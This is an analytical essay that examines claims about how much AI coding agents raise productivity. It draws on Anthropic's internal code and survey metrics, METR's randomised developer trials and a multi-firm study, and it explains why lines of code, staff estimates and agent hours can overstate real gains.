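| 1.67x | Merged pull requests per day | After adopting Claude Code | Before adopting it |
| 5.1x | Commits | May 2026 | December 2025 |
| 8x | Lines merged per day | April to June 2026 | 2024 |
| Over 45x | Volume of code contributed per day | July to September 2026 | 2024 |

Anthropic gives two baselines for the 8x figure. The introduction to *When AI builds itself* compares current output with 2021–2025, while the body uses 2024. Lines per engineer were flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to rise in 2025, so including 2025 raises the baseline. For example, if output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, a rise of 8x over 2024 would be 6.7x over the five-year average. The 2024 baseline is better because it comes before the rise.

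The first three rows of the table are reasonably consistent. If lines grew in step with commits, their level in December 2025 was about 1.6 times that of 2024 (8 divided by 5.1), close to the 67% rise in pull requests. Most of the growth up to the second quarter of 2026 would then have come in five months. This matches Anthropic's statement that growth sped up in 2026, when its models began working alone for longer.

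This also casts doubt on an earlier claim. In September 2025 an Anthropic coder said the company was creating 20 times more code than a few months before, with Claude writing 95% of it, according to Semafor's *Anthropic report shows scale of AI threat to jobs* (2025). Hiring would explain some of the difference between the company's total and the output of each engineer, but a 20-fold rise within months is hard to reconcile with merged code per engineer reaching 8x only in mid-2026. The coder was probably describing something other than merged code, or guessing.

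The 45x in the last row is the hardest figure to interpret, because the public descriptions don't establish whether it uses the same measure as the 8x. The 8x is a count of merged lines, while the 45x measures the average daily volume of code contributed to the codebase, which might be lines and might include code that Anthropic left out of the earlier count. If the measures are the same, code per engineer grew 5.6-fold from one quarter to the next, doubling about every 37 days. That would be much faster than the earlier growth in commits, which doubled about every 64 days from December to May. Such an acceleration is possible, because employees were running many more agents by August.

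The figure could also rise because people other than engineers now contribute code. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that commits by managers have doubled. Financial Express reports that coding sessions with agents among non-technical employees rose from two a month in August 2025 to 90 in May 2026. If Anthropic adds up everybody's code and divides by the number of engineers, the result rises even if no engineer produces more. I would not draw a trend line from 8x to 45x unless Anthropic published figures for both quarters using the same stated definition.

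### What inflates a count of code

Lines per engineer equal the number of changes an engineer makes multiplied by the average number of lines in each change. Suppose AI lets an engineer finish four times as many changes, but writes each one at twice the length the engineer would have. Merged lines then rise 8x. If half of those changes are ones nobody would have bothered to make by hand, the engineer does only twice as much of the work the company used to do, plus extra changes that the company values less.

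Code can be longer without doing more. An agent may add checks for errors that can't occur, or write 200 lines where an experienced engineer would need only 50. It may also write a function again because it didn't notice that the codebase already had one. If it does this in five places, it adds five times as many lines, and a later correction has to change all five copies, which raises the count again. An engineer who merges the copies into one improves the software but adds almost nothing to the total.

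Low-value tasks are harder to spot because the code may be excellent. Anthropic reports that Claude shipped more than 800 fixes in April 2026, which cut one class of errors a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. If the work took Claude the whole month, the time ratio was about 48x. But Anthropic says the fixes would not have happened otherwise, so they were presumably worth less to the company than four years of an engineer's time.

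In Anthropic's workforce study, researchers compared how often code by Claude and code by people was later deleted, removed because of a bug or reverted, and found no significant difference, Financial Express reports. This is evidence against the idea that engineers are merging large amounts of code and soon throwing it away. It doesn't address length or duplication, since a redundant function can stay in a codebase for years. The researchers acknowledge that their indicators miss some aspects of quality, according to Diario TI's *Anthropic registra una menor proporción de contrataciones técnicas iniciales*.

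Many Anthropic employees thought Claude's code was still worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and roughly equal by mid-2026, though the company says not all staff agree. If those employees are right, part of the rise in code volume between 2024 and late 2025 came with a fall in quality.

### What employees estimate

Surveys avoid the problem of counting lines of code, but respondents have to judge how much they would have done without AI. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and were 50% more productive because of it. They estimated that a year earlier the figures had been 28% and 20%. About one in seven said Claude had more than doubled their productivity.

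These averages allow a rough estimate of how much Claude helped with the work it was used for. The answer depends on whether respondents meant a share of the hours their work used to take or a share of the hours they work now. If G is the overall gain, s the share of work and k the gain on that share, the two versions are:

G = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k) for a share of the old hours

G = (1 − s) + s × k for a share of current hours

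| | A year earlier | August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of work done with Claude | 28% | 59% |
| Reported overall gain | 1.2x | 1.5x |
| Implied gain on that work, as a share of old hours | 2.5x | 2.3x |
| Implied gain on that work, as a share of current hours | 1.7x | 1.8x |

On either reading, the gain on work done with Claude hardly changed. Nearly all the reported improvement came from using Claude for more of the work. Even using Claude for all work would give an overall gain of only about 2x on these figures. A 4x gain would have required Claude to become much more helpful on each task.

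Respondents gave the earlier year's figures from memory, which makes the comparison less reliable. Anthropic recruited them through internal channels and by approaching people directly, so employees enthusiastic about AI may have been more likely to answer. It acknowledges that developers in a METR experiment overestimated how much AI had helped them. It responds that the conditions that slowed those developers, such as large codebases they knew well, closely match the work its employees don't delegate to AI. That would explain a real productivity gain on the tasks they do delegate, but it doesn't show that they can estimate the size of the gain.

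In almost every category of task, respondents reported that with Claude they spent somewhat less time and produced considerably more. Some spent much more time on tasks where they used Claude, often because they had to debug its code or work out what it had done. Anthropic could not tell how respondents used the time they saved. More than half said they could fully delegate no more than 20% of their work to Claude. Respondents also estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done without it.

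The more recent estimate comes from a March 2026 poll of 130 people across Anthropic's research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced around 4x as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would without any AI model. The question covered the kinds of projects they would have worked on anyway, so the estimate is close to uplift on old tasks, which METR uses as a lower bound on the gain in value. If everyone had answered accurately, the gain in value for a typical respondent would have been at least 4x.

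Anthropic expects the true uplift to have been somewhat lower than respondents reported, because many of them may not have thought carefully about the definition or about their own biases. It still finds the overall claim plausible and says a significant fraction of its technical staff do their core work several times faster.

Anthropic's article describes the 4x as a median and refers readers to the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the technical report published with that model, for the method. The type of average matters when answers vary widely. If five people answer 1.5x, 2x, 4x, 8x and 30x, the median is 4x, the geometric mean is 4.9x and the ordinary mean is 9.1x. The median is the least sensitive to one very high answer, so it is a sensible summary of what people believe. But it doesn't measure the team's combined gain, because if all five had previously produced equal amounts and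 their answers were correct, the team's output would now be 9.1 times what it was.

The 1.5x figure from August 2025 and the 4x figure from March 2026 are not directly comparable. The first is an average across engineers and researchers, the second is a median among research staff, and respondents were asked different questions. An increase is still credible because Mythos Preview was much stronger than the models available in August.

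### Following the same engineers over time

A company's average productivity can change because its staff changes. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to Infobae. Even if nobody had left, fewer than one in five of the 2026 employees would have worked there during the 2024 baseline. The junior share of its technical departments also fell from 21% in early 2025 to 14%. If experienced engineers produce more, that shift would have raised the average even without AI.

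The shift away from junior staff is too small to explain much. Even if junior employees produced nothing, increasing the share of experienced staff from 79% to 86% would raise average output by only 9%. But new hires could differ in other ways, such as the projects they join or how much code their jobs require.

In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) deal with this by following the same employees before and after they adopted new AI tools. Two of the four researchers are economists at Anthropic. Wilmers is a professor at the MIT Sloan School of Management and Catipon works at the software company Atlassian, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Among engineers, they compared 192 who adopted coding agents with 74 who did not during the period studied. Code output rose sharply after adoption.

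Comparing each person with their earlier self removes fixed differences between people, such as talent or a habit of writing long programs, and comparing adopters with non-adopters removes changes that affect everyone, such as a deadline or a faster testing system. Suppose adopters' output triples from 10 commits a week to 30, while non-adopters' output rises from 10 to 15. Something other than adoption seems to have raised output 1.5x, so the agent's estimated effect is 3 ÷ 1.5, or 2x.

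The method fails if something else changes for the adopters at the same time. An engineer might start using an agent because she has just taken on a large new project, which would have meant more code anyway. If the project alone would have raised her output by 50%, the agent's true effect in the example is only 1.33x. According to Diario TI, the study acknowledges that adoption was not random and that people with more ambitious projects had more reason to use agents.

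The comparison group is also unusual, because engineers who had not taken up coding agents at a company that sells one may have had jobs that suited agents badly. The groups can also affect each other. If non-adopters spend more time reviewing the adopters' extra code, their own output falls and the agents' effect looks larger than it is, but the effect looks smaller if non-adopters benefit from tools the adopters build. A company could avoid the first two problems by choosing at random who gets a new agent first.

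This is still better evidence of cause than any of Anthropic's before-and-after ratios. It makes hiring an unlikely explanation for the rise in code. But it measures the amount of code, so it still includes the effects of longer programs and less valuable tasks.

The study reports gains in other departments as well, which TechRadar's *Anthropic says its workforce has been getting older* sets beside the rise in commits. Between December 2025 and May 2026, output per employee changed as follows:

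| Output per employee | Change |
|---|---|
| Commits per engineer | 5.1x |
| Data queries per data scientist | 3.1x |
| Contracts processed per legal employee | 3.1x |
| Deals closed per salesperson | 1.7x |
| Hires per recruiter | 1.4x |
| Invoices processed per accounts payable employee | 1.4x |

Commits and data queries, which employees can increase on their own, rose more than deals, hires and invoices, which depend on people outside the company. Contracts are an exception to this pattern. Anthropic was also growing extremely fast, and growth alone can raise these numbers. A salesperson closes more deals when more customers want the product, and the accounts department processes more invoices when more arrive. For these departments, comparing two dates can't show how much of the increase came from Claude and how much came from extra business.

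### Agent hours and human attention

In March 2026, Anthropic's agents worked more hours than its employees for the first time. By August, agents that employees directed in interactive sessions were working six hours for every human hour, and 19 in the research organisations, according to Financial Express.

These ratios measure how much the company uses its agents. According to Diario TI, the study assumes that people work 40 hours a week. For agents, it adds up the running time of every agent and subagent (a helper that another agent starts). This includes time spent generating text and using tools, but not waits of more than 30 minutes. One session that divides a job among ten subagents for an hour therefore counts as at least ten hours. If employees worked 50 hours a week, the ratio of six to one would be 4.8 to one. A model that did the same work twice as fast would halve the agents'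 hours, so the ratio could fall while productivity rose.

In interactive sessions, Claude also spends about 80% of the time waiting for a person to respond. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, describes the figure as 80% of delays, but TechRadar, Business Today and Diario TI all give it as a share of session time.

If an agent spends 80 minutes of a 100-minute session waiting for a person, the session would still take 80 minutes with an infinitely fast model, a gain of 1.25x. Halving the wait would cut the session to 60 minutes, a gain of 1.67x. Employees can make up for the delay by running several sessions at once, but each extra session needs the same person's attention. Hochstein (2026) points out in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An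 idle agent may cost very little, and a company might reasonably prefer having several agents wait to having an engineer wait for one.

The volume of text is a more serious limit. According to the study's estimate, reported by Financial Express, an employee in engineering and research would need 424 hours a week, or more than ten full working weeks, to read everything their interactive sessions produce. Much of this text is intermediate output that nobody needs to read, but engineers who "direct and review" Claude's work must still be selective about what they read and rely heavily on tests and automated reviewers.

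Anthropic also reports that Claude succeeded in 76% of its most open-ended coding sessions in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A separate Claude model judged the sessions, counting one as a success when the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. An employee with too much to read may fail to correct a mistake, and the judge might then count the session as a success. Anthropic notes that changes in workload can also move the rate in the short term.

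Managing agents adds work. Meta-work, the study's term for work such as building tools to monitor agents and coordinating their tasks, rose from 10% to 22% of interactive sessions between autumn 2025 and spring 2026. The median employee also spent 20% more time in meetings than a year earlier. Some of the additional code at Anthropic therefore exists to manage the agents that write the rest, and it increases code per engineer just as code for a new product would.

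### Revenue and internal use of Claude

In its prospectus, Anthropic extends the argument from code to the whole business. Its revenue from July to September 2026 was 86 times its revenue in the last quarter of 2024, while its headcount grew a little more than fivefold. Revenue per employee was $6.6 million over the latest 12 months, up from $1.4 million the year before, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Anthropic attributes this partly to its employees' use of Claude.

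Revenue per employee is a poor measure of that effect. Anthropic sells access to models that run in data centres, so when customers use them ten times as much, revenue can rise tenfold without any employee working faster. Mint reports $900.9 billion in long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing. A business that relies this heavily on machines can have very high revenue per employee even if its staff are no more productive than other companies' staff.

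Anthropic also values its own use of Claude at the rates it charges customers. In April 2026, that value exceeded the company's monthly staff costs, excluding pay in shares, for the first time. It rose more than 250-fold between January and September. This figure measures usage rather than output, and Anthropic does not have to pay customer rates. Employees who can use a model freely will use it for things they would never buy at those rates. The rise is also far larger than any reported rise in code per engineer, even over a longer period. Some of the difference reflects a larger staff and the use of Claude for experiments, training data and safety tests, but some may reflect use that produces little of value.

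Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it calculates several operating metrics from internal data and that no third party has verified them, according to Infobae. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, identifies AI that improves itself as the core of the company's business plan, which gives Anthropic a reason to present these metrics favourably.

OpenAI has also published a comparison of token use by its employees, businesses and individual customers, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*. Tokens are the small units of text that models read and write. More senior and more intensive users mostly worked with the coding agent, while individual customers mostly used the chatbot. Like Anthropic's agent hours, token counts rise whether an agent is solving a hard problem or making no progress, so they can't be converted into a productivity multiplier.

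## Experiments that time developers with and without AI

Anthropic compared engineers who adopted coding agents with engineers who did not, but the engineers chose when to adopt. An experiment can remove this weakness. METR has run two trials that randomly assigned whether a developer could use AI on each task. In the first, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. The second began in August 2025 and suggests that AI saves time, but METR doesn't trust the estimate because so many developers avoided working without AI. Both trials tested AI tools from 2025, so they are more useful for learning how to judge a productivity claim than for estimating how much today's agents help.

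### What random assignment isolates

If a developer gives easy tasks to AI and does hard ones by hand, the AI tasks will finish sooner even if the AI contributes nothing. Flipping a coin to decide whether each task is done with AI prevents this, provided the developer describes the task before the flip. Hard tasks are then equally likely to be done with or without AI, and the same person works both ways. With enough tasks, any remaining difference in average time comes from AI.

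Random assignment makes the comparison fair only for tasks that enter the experiment. It gives no information about tasks that developers hold back, or about work that people take on because AI has made it faster. In the terms used earlier, METR thinks the tasks in its trials plausibly lie somewhere between old tasks and new ones, which makes the results harder to interpret. These trials also measure the effect of being allowed to use AI, since developers may choose not to use it. Because they time single tasks, they can't show whether a team ships its product sooner or whether the code will be harder to maintain in two years.

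### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and the developers had worked on them for an average of five years. METR paid the developers $150 an hour. They listed real work they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, split into tasks of about two hours or less. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly assigned whether they could use AI for it.

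The developers could use any AI tools they liked on 136 tasks and no generative AI on the other 110. When AI was allowed, most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. The developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including corrections after a colleague's review.

| | Effect of AI on task time | Equivalent multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less | 1.64x |
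| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less | 1.61x |
| Forecast by the developers | 24% less | 1.32x |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 1.25x |
| Measured | 19% more | 0.84x |

Tasks took 34% longer on average with AI than without it, but random assignment of the 246 tasks happened to put slightly harder ones in the AI group, judging by the developers' own forecasts. Becker and colleagues adjusted for this with a regression, which lowered the estimate to 19% more time, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%.

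The developers had a fair idea of which tasks would take long. Their forecasts correlated with the actual times at 0.64 for AI tasks and 0.59 for the rest. But they misjudged how AI affected their speed, and using it for weeks barely changed their minds.

### Why AI slowed these developers down

METR labelled 143 hours of screen recordings by activity, in steps of about ten seconds. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time prompting, waiting for output (4% of their time), and reviewing and cleaning it up (9%), and were also idle somewhat more often. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, and most reported making major changes to the code they accepted.

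Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the slowdown was greater on tasks they knew better. The projects were large and complex, the AI was unreliable, and it lacked unwritten knowledge about how each project worked. These findings are more speculative than the main result because 16 developers are too few to divide into groups with much confidence.

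A short learning period is unlikely to explain the slowdown. Only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but those who had used it slowed down by a similar amount, and there was no clear improvement over the first 30 to 50 hours of use. Inexperience could still be the cause if working well with an agent takes months to learn.

The trial also shows how counting lines of code can mislead. Developers wrote 47% more lines per forecast hour when they could use AI. Because their tasks took 19% longer, they wrote roughly 24% more lines per hour actually worked. A company that measured productivity in lines would have reported a gain on the same tasks where METR measured a slowdown.

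None of this describes current agents. METR later estimated that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of only about an hour, even when measured by how long tasks take people new to a project. The tasks in the trial averaged two hours for people who knew the code well. Becker and colleagues warned that better models could soon speed up developers in the same setting. They had preliminary evidence that an agent working alone could often write the core of a solution, though it tended to leave out tests and documentation or break the project's style rules.

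### The follow-up and its missing developers

In August 2025 METR started again with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. They had a median of ten years' experience and completed more than 800 tasks across 143 codebases, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial. METR (2026) published the results in February:

| Developers | Change in task time with AI | 95% interval | Equivalent multiplier |
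|---|---|---|---|
| Returning | 18% less | 38% less to 9% more | 1.22x |
| New recruits | 4% less | 15% less to 9% more | 1.04x |

Both intervals include zero, so neither group's result rules out that AI made no difference. The change since the first trial is clearer. If we treat the trials as independent, the published intervals imply that AI's effect on task time improved by about 31%, with a range of roughly 5% to 50%. This estimate is rough because the ten developers who returned may differ from the six who did not.

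The returning developers took 18% less time with AI in METR's follow-up, after the original study had found that AI increased the time taken by 19%. METR writes the newer result as "a speedup of -18%", which is easy to misread as a slowdown. *Vibe Coding* (Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on AI-assisted programming, wrongly says the follow-up left the original group's estimate essentially unchanged.

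METR calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the improvement, mainly because some developers and tasks are missing from it. More developers than before declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take him 20.

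For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take five hours without AI. AI saves 4% of the time on eight of them and 80% on the other two.

| | Time without AI | Time with AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight ordinary tasks | 40 hours | 38.4 hours | 4% |
| Two tasks that suit AI | 10 hours | 2 hours | 80% |
| All ten tasks | 50 hours | 40.4 hours | 19% |

A large enough trial would find a saving of about 19% if the developer submits all ten tasks, but 4% if she keeps back the two that suit AI. The coin flip works properly in both cases, and no statistical test on the eight submitted tasks would detect the problem. Losing enthusiastic developers biases the estimate in the same way.

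Some people also failed to finish tasks after learning that they had to do them by hand, and one developer completed none of his. This biases the comparison. For example, if each side had four tasks that would take 2, 2, 2 and 10 hours by hand, and AI cut every one by a quarter, the true averages would be 4 hours without AI and 3 with it. If a developer abandoned the ten-hour task on the no-AI side, the average there would drop to 2 hours, and AI would appear to make tasks take 50% longer. Adjusting for forecast difficulty would help only if the developer had foreseen that the task would be long.

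METR concludes that its estimate is probably a lower bound on the true effect for these developers. It also says that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias, though the missing developers may be the ones who use AI most.

The argument for a lower bound depends on the withheld tasks being the ones where AI saves the most time. That is likely, but the evidence for it is developers' own expectations, which the first trial showed can be wrong. People may also dislike working without AI for reasons other than speed. Some developers in the first trial said the work took less effort with AI, and many kept using Cursor afterwards. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to put up with tedious work. Refusing to work without AI is therefore good evidence that a developer values it, but weaker evidence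 that it makes them several times faster.

A few problems could push the estimate the other way. For example, some developers said the quality of their work differed between the two conditions, including how many tests and how much documentation they wrote. If they wrote less of either with AI, that would account for part of the time saved.

### Timing work that an agent does alone

A clock is enough to time a developer using a completion tool, because they work on one task at a time. Agents make timing harder because the developer may switch to another task while the agent runs. Several people in the follow-up told METR they found it hard to report how long a task had taken.

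Suppose a task takes a developer an hour by hand. With an agent, the developer spends 10 minutes writing instructions, leaves the agent running for 40 minutes and spends 10 minutes checking the result. The task still takes an hour from start to finish, but the developer works for only 20 minutes of it. The speedup is therefore 3x if measured by the developer's working time, and there is none if measured by elapsed time.

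The right multiplier depends on what the developer did during those 40 minutes. If they did 40 minutes of useful work on something else, it is 3x. If they lost ten minutes of that work to switching between the tasks, the agent's task used 30 minutes of their time and the multiplier is 2x. If they just waited, it is 1x. A developer running five agents has to divide the time lost to each interruption among five tasks, and two honest developers could do so very differently.

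One solution is to randomise people instead of tasks, so that each developer uses AI for everything or for nothing, and then compare what they finish. This removes the need to divide time between tasks. METR lists this design among its options but notes that even more developers might refuse to take part, and that detecting the same effect would require a larger sample. METR is also considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay.

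Better agents make all these designs more expensive, because somebody has to do the control tasks without AI. At $150 an hour, a task costs $300 if it takes two hours with AI and $3,000 if it takes 20 hours without it. This is one reason METR has looked for substitutes, such as its analysis of 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from its own technical staff.

### How much the effect varies

Some people could gain a lot from AI even if the average saving is only a few percent. TFD (2026), a pseudonymous blogger, looked for such gains by reanalysing the data METR released, in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*. The estimated time saving was 6% across the whole sample, 12% on tasks where developers had predicted that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the rest. The predictions therefore had some value, but the tasks that developers expected to benefit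 greatly showed only a modest gain.

TFD also estimated the effect for each developer. Because each person completed few tasks, it used a model that pulls individual estimates towards the group average. The largest estimated effect was a 25% time saving.

The post then tries to allow for the missing data by assuming that half the tasks and half the developers are absent and resemble the most favourable cases in the sample. This gives an overall time saving of about 20%, or 1.25x. TFD cautions that this is a heuristic that can't truly correct for selection, because nobody has data on the missing observations. The author chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a large difference, did not calculate the uncertainty, and does not offer 20% as a best guess.

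The actual saving could also have been higher than this figure. Cutting a job from 20 hours to two saves 90% of the time, far more than any saving TFD estimated from the sample. If one task in five were like that and the rest had the average 6% saving, the overall saving would be 23% for tasks of equal length, and more if the withheld tasks were longer. How much time AI saved these developers in late 2025 therefore depends mostly on how common such tasks were, which the trial could not measure.

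### Trials that found clear gains

The best-known positive result comes from a 2023 trial of GitHub Copilot by Peng and three co-authors. According to Michels and colleagues, GitHub's own researchers asked 95 developers to write a simple web server in JavaScript. Those with Copilot took about 56% less time, which means they worked 2.3 times as fast. *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) describes the same result as a 55.8% increase in productivity, which would mean they worked only 1.56 times as fast.

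In 2024, Paradis and colleagues ran a trial at Google that gave 96 full-time engineers a more realistic assignment. *Usage, Effects and Requirements for AI Coding Assistants in the Enterprise* (2026) describes the assignment as a complex task of the kind found in a large company, and lists three AI features used in the trial: code completion, a tool that adapts pasted code to its surroundings, and a tool that turns plain English into code. AI reduced the time taken by 21%, a 1.27x speedup.

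| Trial | Developers | Work | AI tools | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and co-authors, 2023 | 95 | A simple program written from scratch | Copilot | 2.3x |
| Paradis and colleagues, 2024 | 96 | One complex company task | Google's completion and editing features | 1.27x |
| METR, early 2025 | 16 | Their own tasks in mature projects | Mostly Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet | 0.84x |
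| METR, late 2025, returning | 10 | Their own tasks | Newer tools, including agents | 1.22x |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | 47 | Their own tasks in more varied projects | Newer tools, including agents | 1.04x |

Much of the difference comes from the task. Writing a basic web server requires no knowledge of an existing codebase, and the work is finished when it passes automatic tests. Becker and colleagues add that models have probably seen many similar programs in training. In a mature project, the code has to work with a million other lines and meet a reviewer's standards for style, tests and documentation. The developer may also know the answer already, so explaining the task to an AI takes longer than typing the change.

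The gains also depend on experience. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) reports that Peng's trial found larger gains among less experienced programmers, and cites a review of 39 studies that found strong effects of task type, experience and familiarity with the code. METR deliberately chose very experienced developers. Company-wide field trials also found gains, especially among less experienced developers, but they counted completed tasks instead of timing work defined in advance.

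Differences between the tools do not explain why some experiments found larger gains than others. Quispe and Xu point out that the experiments before METR's study tested completion or chat tools, so the largest gain came from one of the weakest tools. That is a good reason not to treat these multipliers as a trend over time, since a simple exercise with an old tool can show a larger gain than difficult work with a much better one.

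Michels and colleagues suggest that most of the disagreement arises because AI speeds up work on new code, while the gains shrink or reverse on mature codebases. They acknowledge that no study in their review was designed to test this. The first METR trial is consistent with their explanation, but the follow-up doesn't clearly support it. Returning developers, who had been recruited from large, mature projects, had a larger estimated time saving than new recruits, whose projects included smaller and newer ones. The intervals overlap too much for this difference to refute the explanation, and the two groups may have withheld different tasks.

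### A randomised pilot with 2026 models

METR's research note *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 2026) avoids the problem of withheld tasks by giving everyone the same one. Participants had eight hours of active working time to reduce the running time of a script that fine-tunes an AI model (trains it further for a particular purpose). METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, or the newer Claude Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8x.

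The pilot compares two AI models, so it doesn't measure how much faster people work with AI than without it. Multiplying 1.8x by a result from the 2025 trials would be a mistake, because those trials involved different people, tasks and models. But the pilot is evidence that, within a single year, a better model can still make a large difference to people who already have a strong one.

Counting only active human time also makes it clear that the time an agent spends running alone should be excluded. This suits a company whose scarce resource is its researchers' attention, but it would overstate the benefit of a model that needs many hours of expensive computing to save one hour of a person's time.

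The 1.8x applies to one task with an easily measured goal, and it may depend on the point at which the groups are compared. Optimizing a program often brings large gains early and small ones later. If the Opus 4.6 group had made little progress in its last few hours, even a slightly better result with Fable 5 would look like a large saving of time. METR describes the study as a pilot of the method, and its research notes go through less review than its full reports.

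### Staff estimates after the 2025 result

The developers in the first trial overestimated the benefit of AI by about 40 percentage points, and some people use this to dismiss the estimates that AI companies collect from their staff. These include Anthropic's median of 4x from March 2026 and 12x from informal polls that October. The Indian Express reports 12x as the average for people using the company's best internal model, double what staff had reported for Mythos 5 a few months earlier, but Infobae describes 12x as the upper end of the answers. Infobae adds that METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because employees put little effort into their answers and because a gain for one person is not an equal gain for the company.

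The 2025 result can't supply a correction for these numbers. The developers believed their tasks took 80% of the usual time, when they really took 119%, so they overstated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. There are at least two ways to apply the same error to a new estimate:

| Staff estimate | If they overstate speed by the same factor | If they understate task time by the same 39 points |
|---|---|---|
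| 4x | 2.7x | 1.6x |
| 12x | 8.1x | 2.1x |

The trial gives no reason to prefer one column over the other, and the true error in 2026 could be smaller or larger than either. People might notice a fourfold gain more reliably than a small loss. But many engineers at AI companies have hardly worked without AI for months, so they may have lost their point of comparison. The developers in the trial did nearly half their tasks without AI and still misjudged its effect.

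The trial shows that developers can be sincere, expert and recently experienced with the tools and still get even the direction of the effect wrong. So when staff report a gain, it matters what the company compared their answers with. As far as METR knows, its 2025 trial is the only study that has collected both estimates and experimental results on the same measure from the same developers, so nobody has a good idea of how the error changes as the tools improve.

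Other surveys at least let readers check whether the answers are consistent. In METR's survey of 349 technical workers from February to April 2026, the median respondent reported working 3x as fast with AI, but the medians for three questions about the value of their work ranged from 1.4x to 2x. Two of those three questions should have produced roughly the same answer and didn't, which suggests that many people can't estimate such gains precisely. The sample was also far from random, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded.

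METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 result or overcorrected in response to it, or their work may suit AI less well. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. METR also examined seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

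## From more code to more finished software

METR's trials timed single tasks, but studies that follow code through to finished software find that most of the gain in code written is lost before the work is finished. At companies that adopted coding agents, engineers wrote about 30% more code, but finished work rose by 12% at most and perhaps not at all. Among developers on GitHub, AI tools raised commits by up to 180% and releases by 30%, while total use of newly launched apps stayed flat or fell. Code review explains part of the loss.

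### Why review limits output

Suppose a team writes 30 pull requests a week, each takes an hour to review, and the engineers have 40 hours a week for reviewing. If AI doubles that to 60 pull requests, the team can still review only 40, so it merges a third more than before and the review queue grows by 20 every week. To clear the queue, the engineers can take hours from other work, read each change less carefully, or merge some changes that no person has read.

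Some of the gain is lost before review, because coding is a small part of the job. Houck and colleagues report that the average developer spends about 15% of the day writing new code, or 25–30% including testing and debugging. By Amdahl's law, making the writing instantaneous would speed up the whole job by at most 1.18x, and making testing and debugging instantaneous too would raise that limit to about 1.43x. These limits hold only if the rest of the job stays the same, and an engineer who hands the coding to several agents may be able to rearrange that as well.

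### What changed at 718 companies

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) provides the best evidence on ordinary companies. It uses records from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking what engineering teams do. The records cover code changes, assigned tasks and meetings at 718 firms from January 2021 to March 2026.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, which allows a staggered difference-in-differences design. Like the study of Anthropic's engineers, this design subtracts the change among non-adopters from the change among adopters, but here a company counts as a non-adopter until it adopts. If company A adopts an agent in January and company B in July, B is part of the comparison for A until July. After that, companies that still have no agent provide the comparison for both. Using many adoption dates makes one unusual month less likely to distort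 the result.

The design assumes that, without AI, early and late adopters would have followed similar paths. Chen and Stratton find this plausible because the adoption date often depends on how long a company's security checks, legal approval and small trials take. The assumption would fail if companies tended to buy agents just before a large project. In a post that used the same kind of data to study AI assistants, they dated a firm's adoption from its first use of a business licence for Copilot or Cursor. Such an estimate includes employees who rarely open the tool, so it is lower than the effect on a regular user.

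| Change after adoption | Assistants | Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code added | 12% more | 30% more |
| Commits | 9% more | 20% more |
| Pull requests | 5% more | 23% more |
| Finished tasks and projects | No clear change | No clear change; a rise above 12% ruled out |

All three coding gains from agents are statistically significant, but only the rise in commits is significant for assistants. To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted the tasks that companies marked as resolved and the larger projects they completed. A task is marked as resolved once its code is running in the company's product. The results are compatible with no gain in finished work, but also with a gain of 5% or 10%. If code rose by 30% and finished work by no more than 12%, pass-through was at most 40%. That limit is approximate because the 30% is an estimate.

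A count of tasks would miss a gain if each task had become bigger, so Chen and Stratton trained a model to predict how long an engineer would need for each one. The average predicted time did not change. Companies could also have used the gain to employ fewer people. The study rules out a fall of more than 2.9% in total employment after firms adopted agents, but its estimate for engineers is much less precise and rules out only a fall of more than 13.8%. A company that finished the same work with 10% fewer engineers would have a multiplier of 1.11x, and this study might not detect it.

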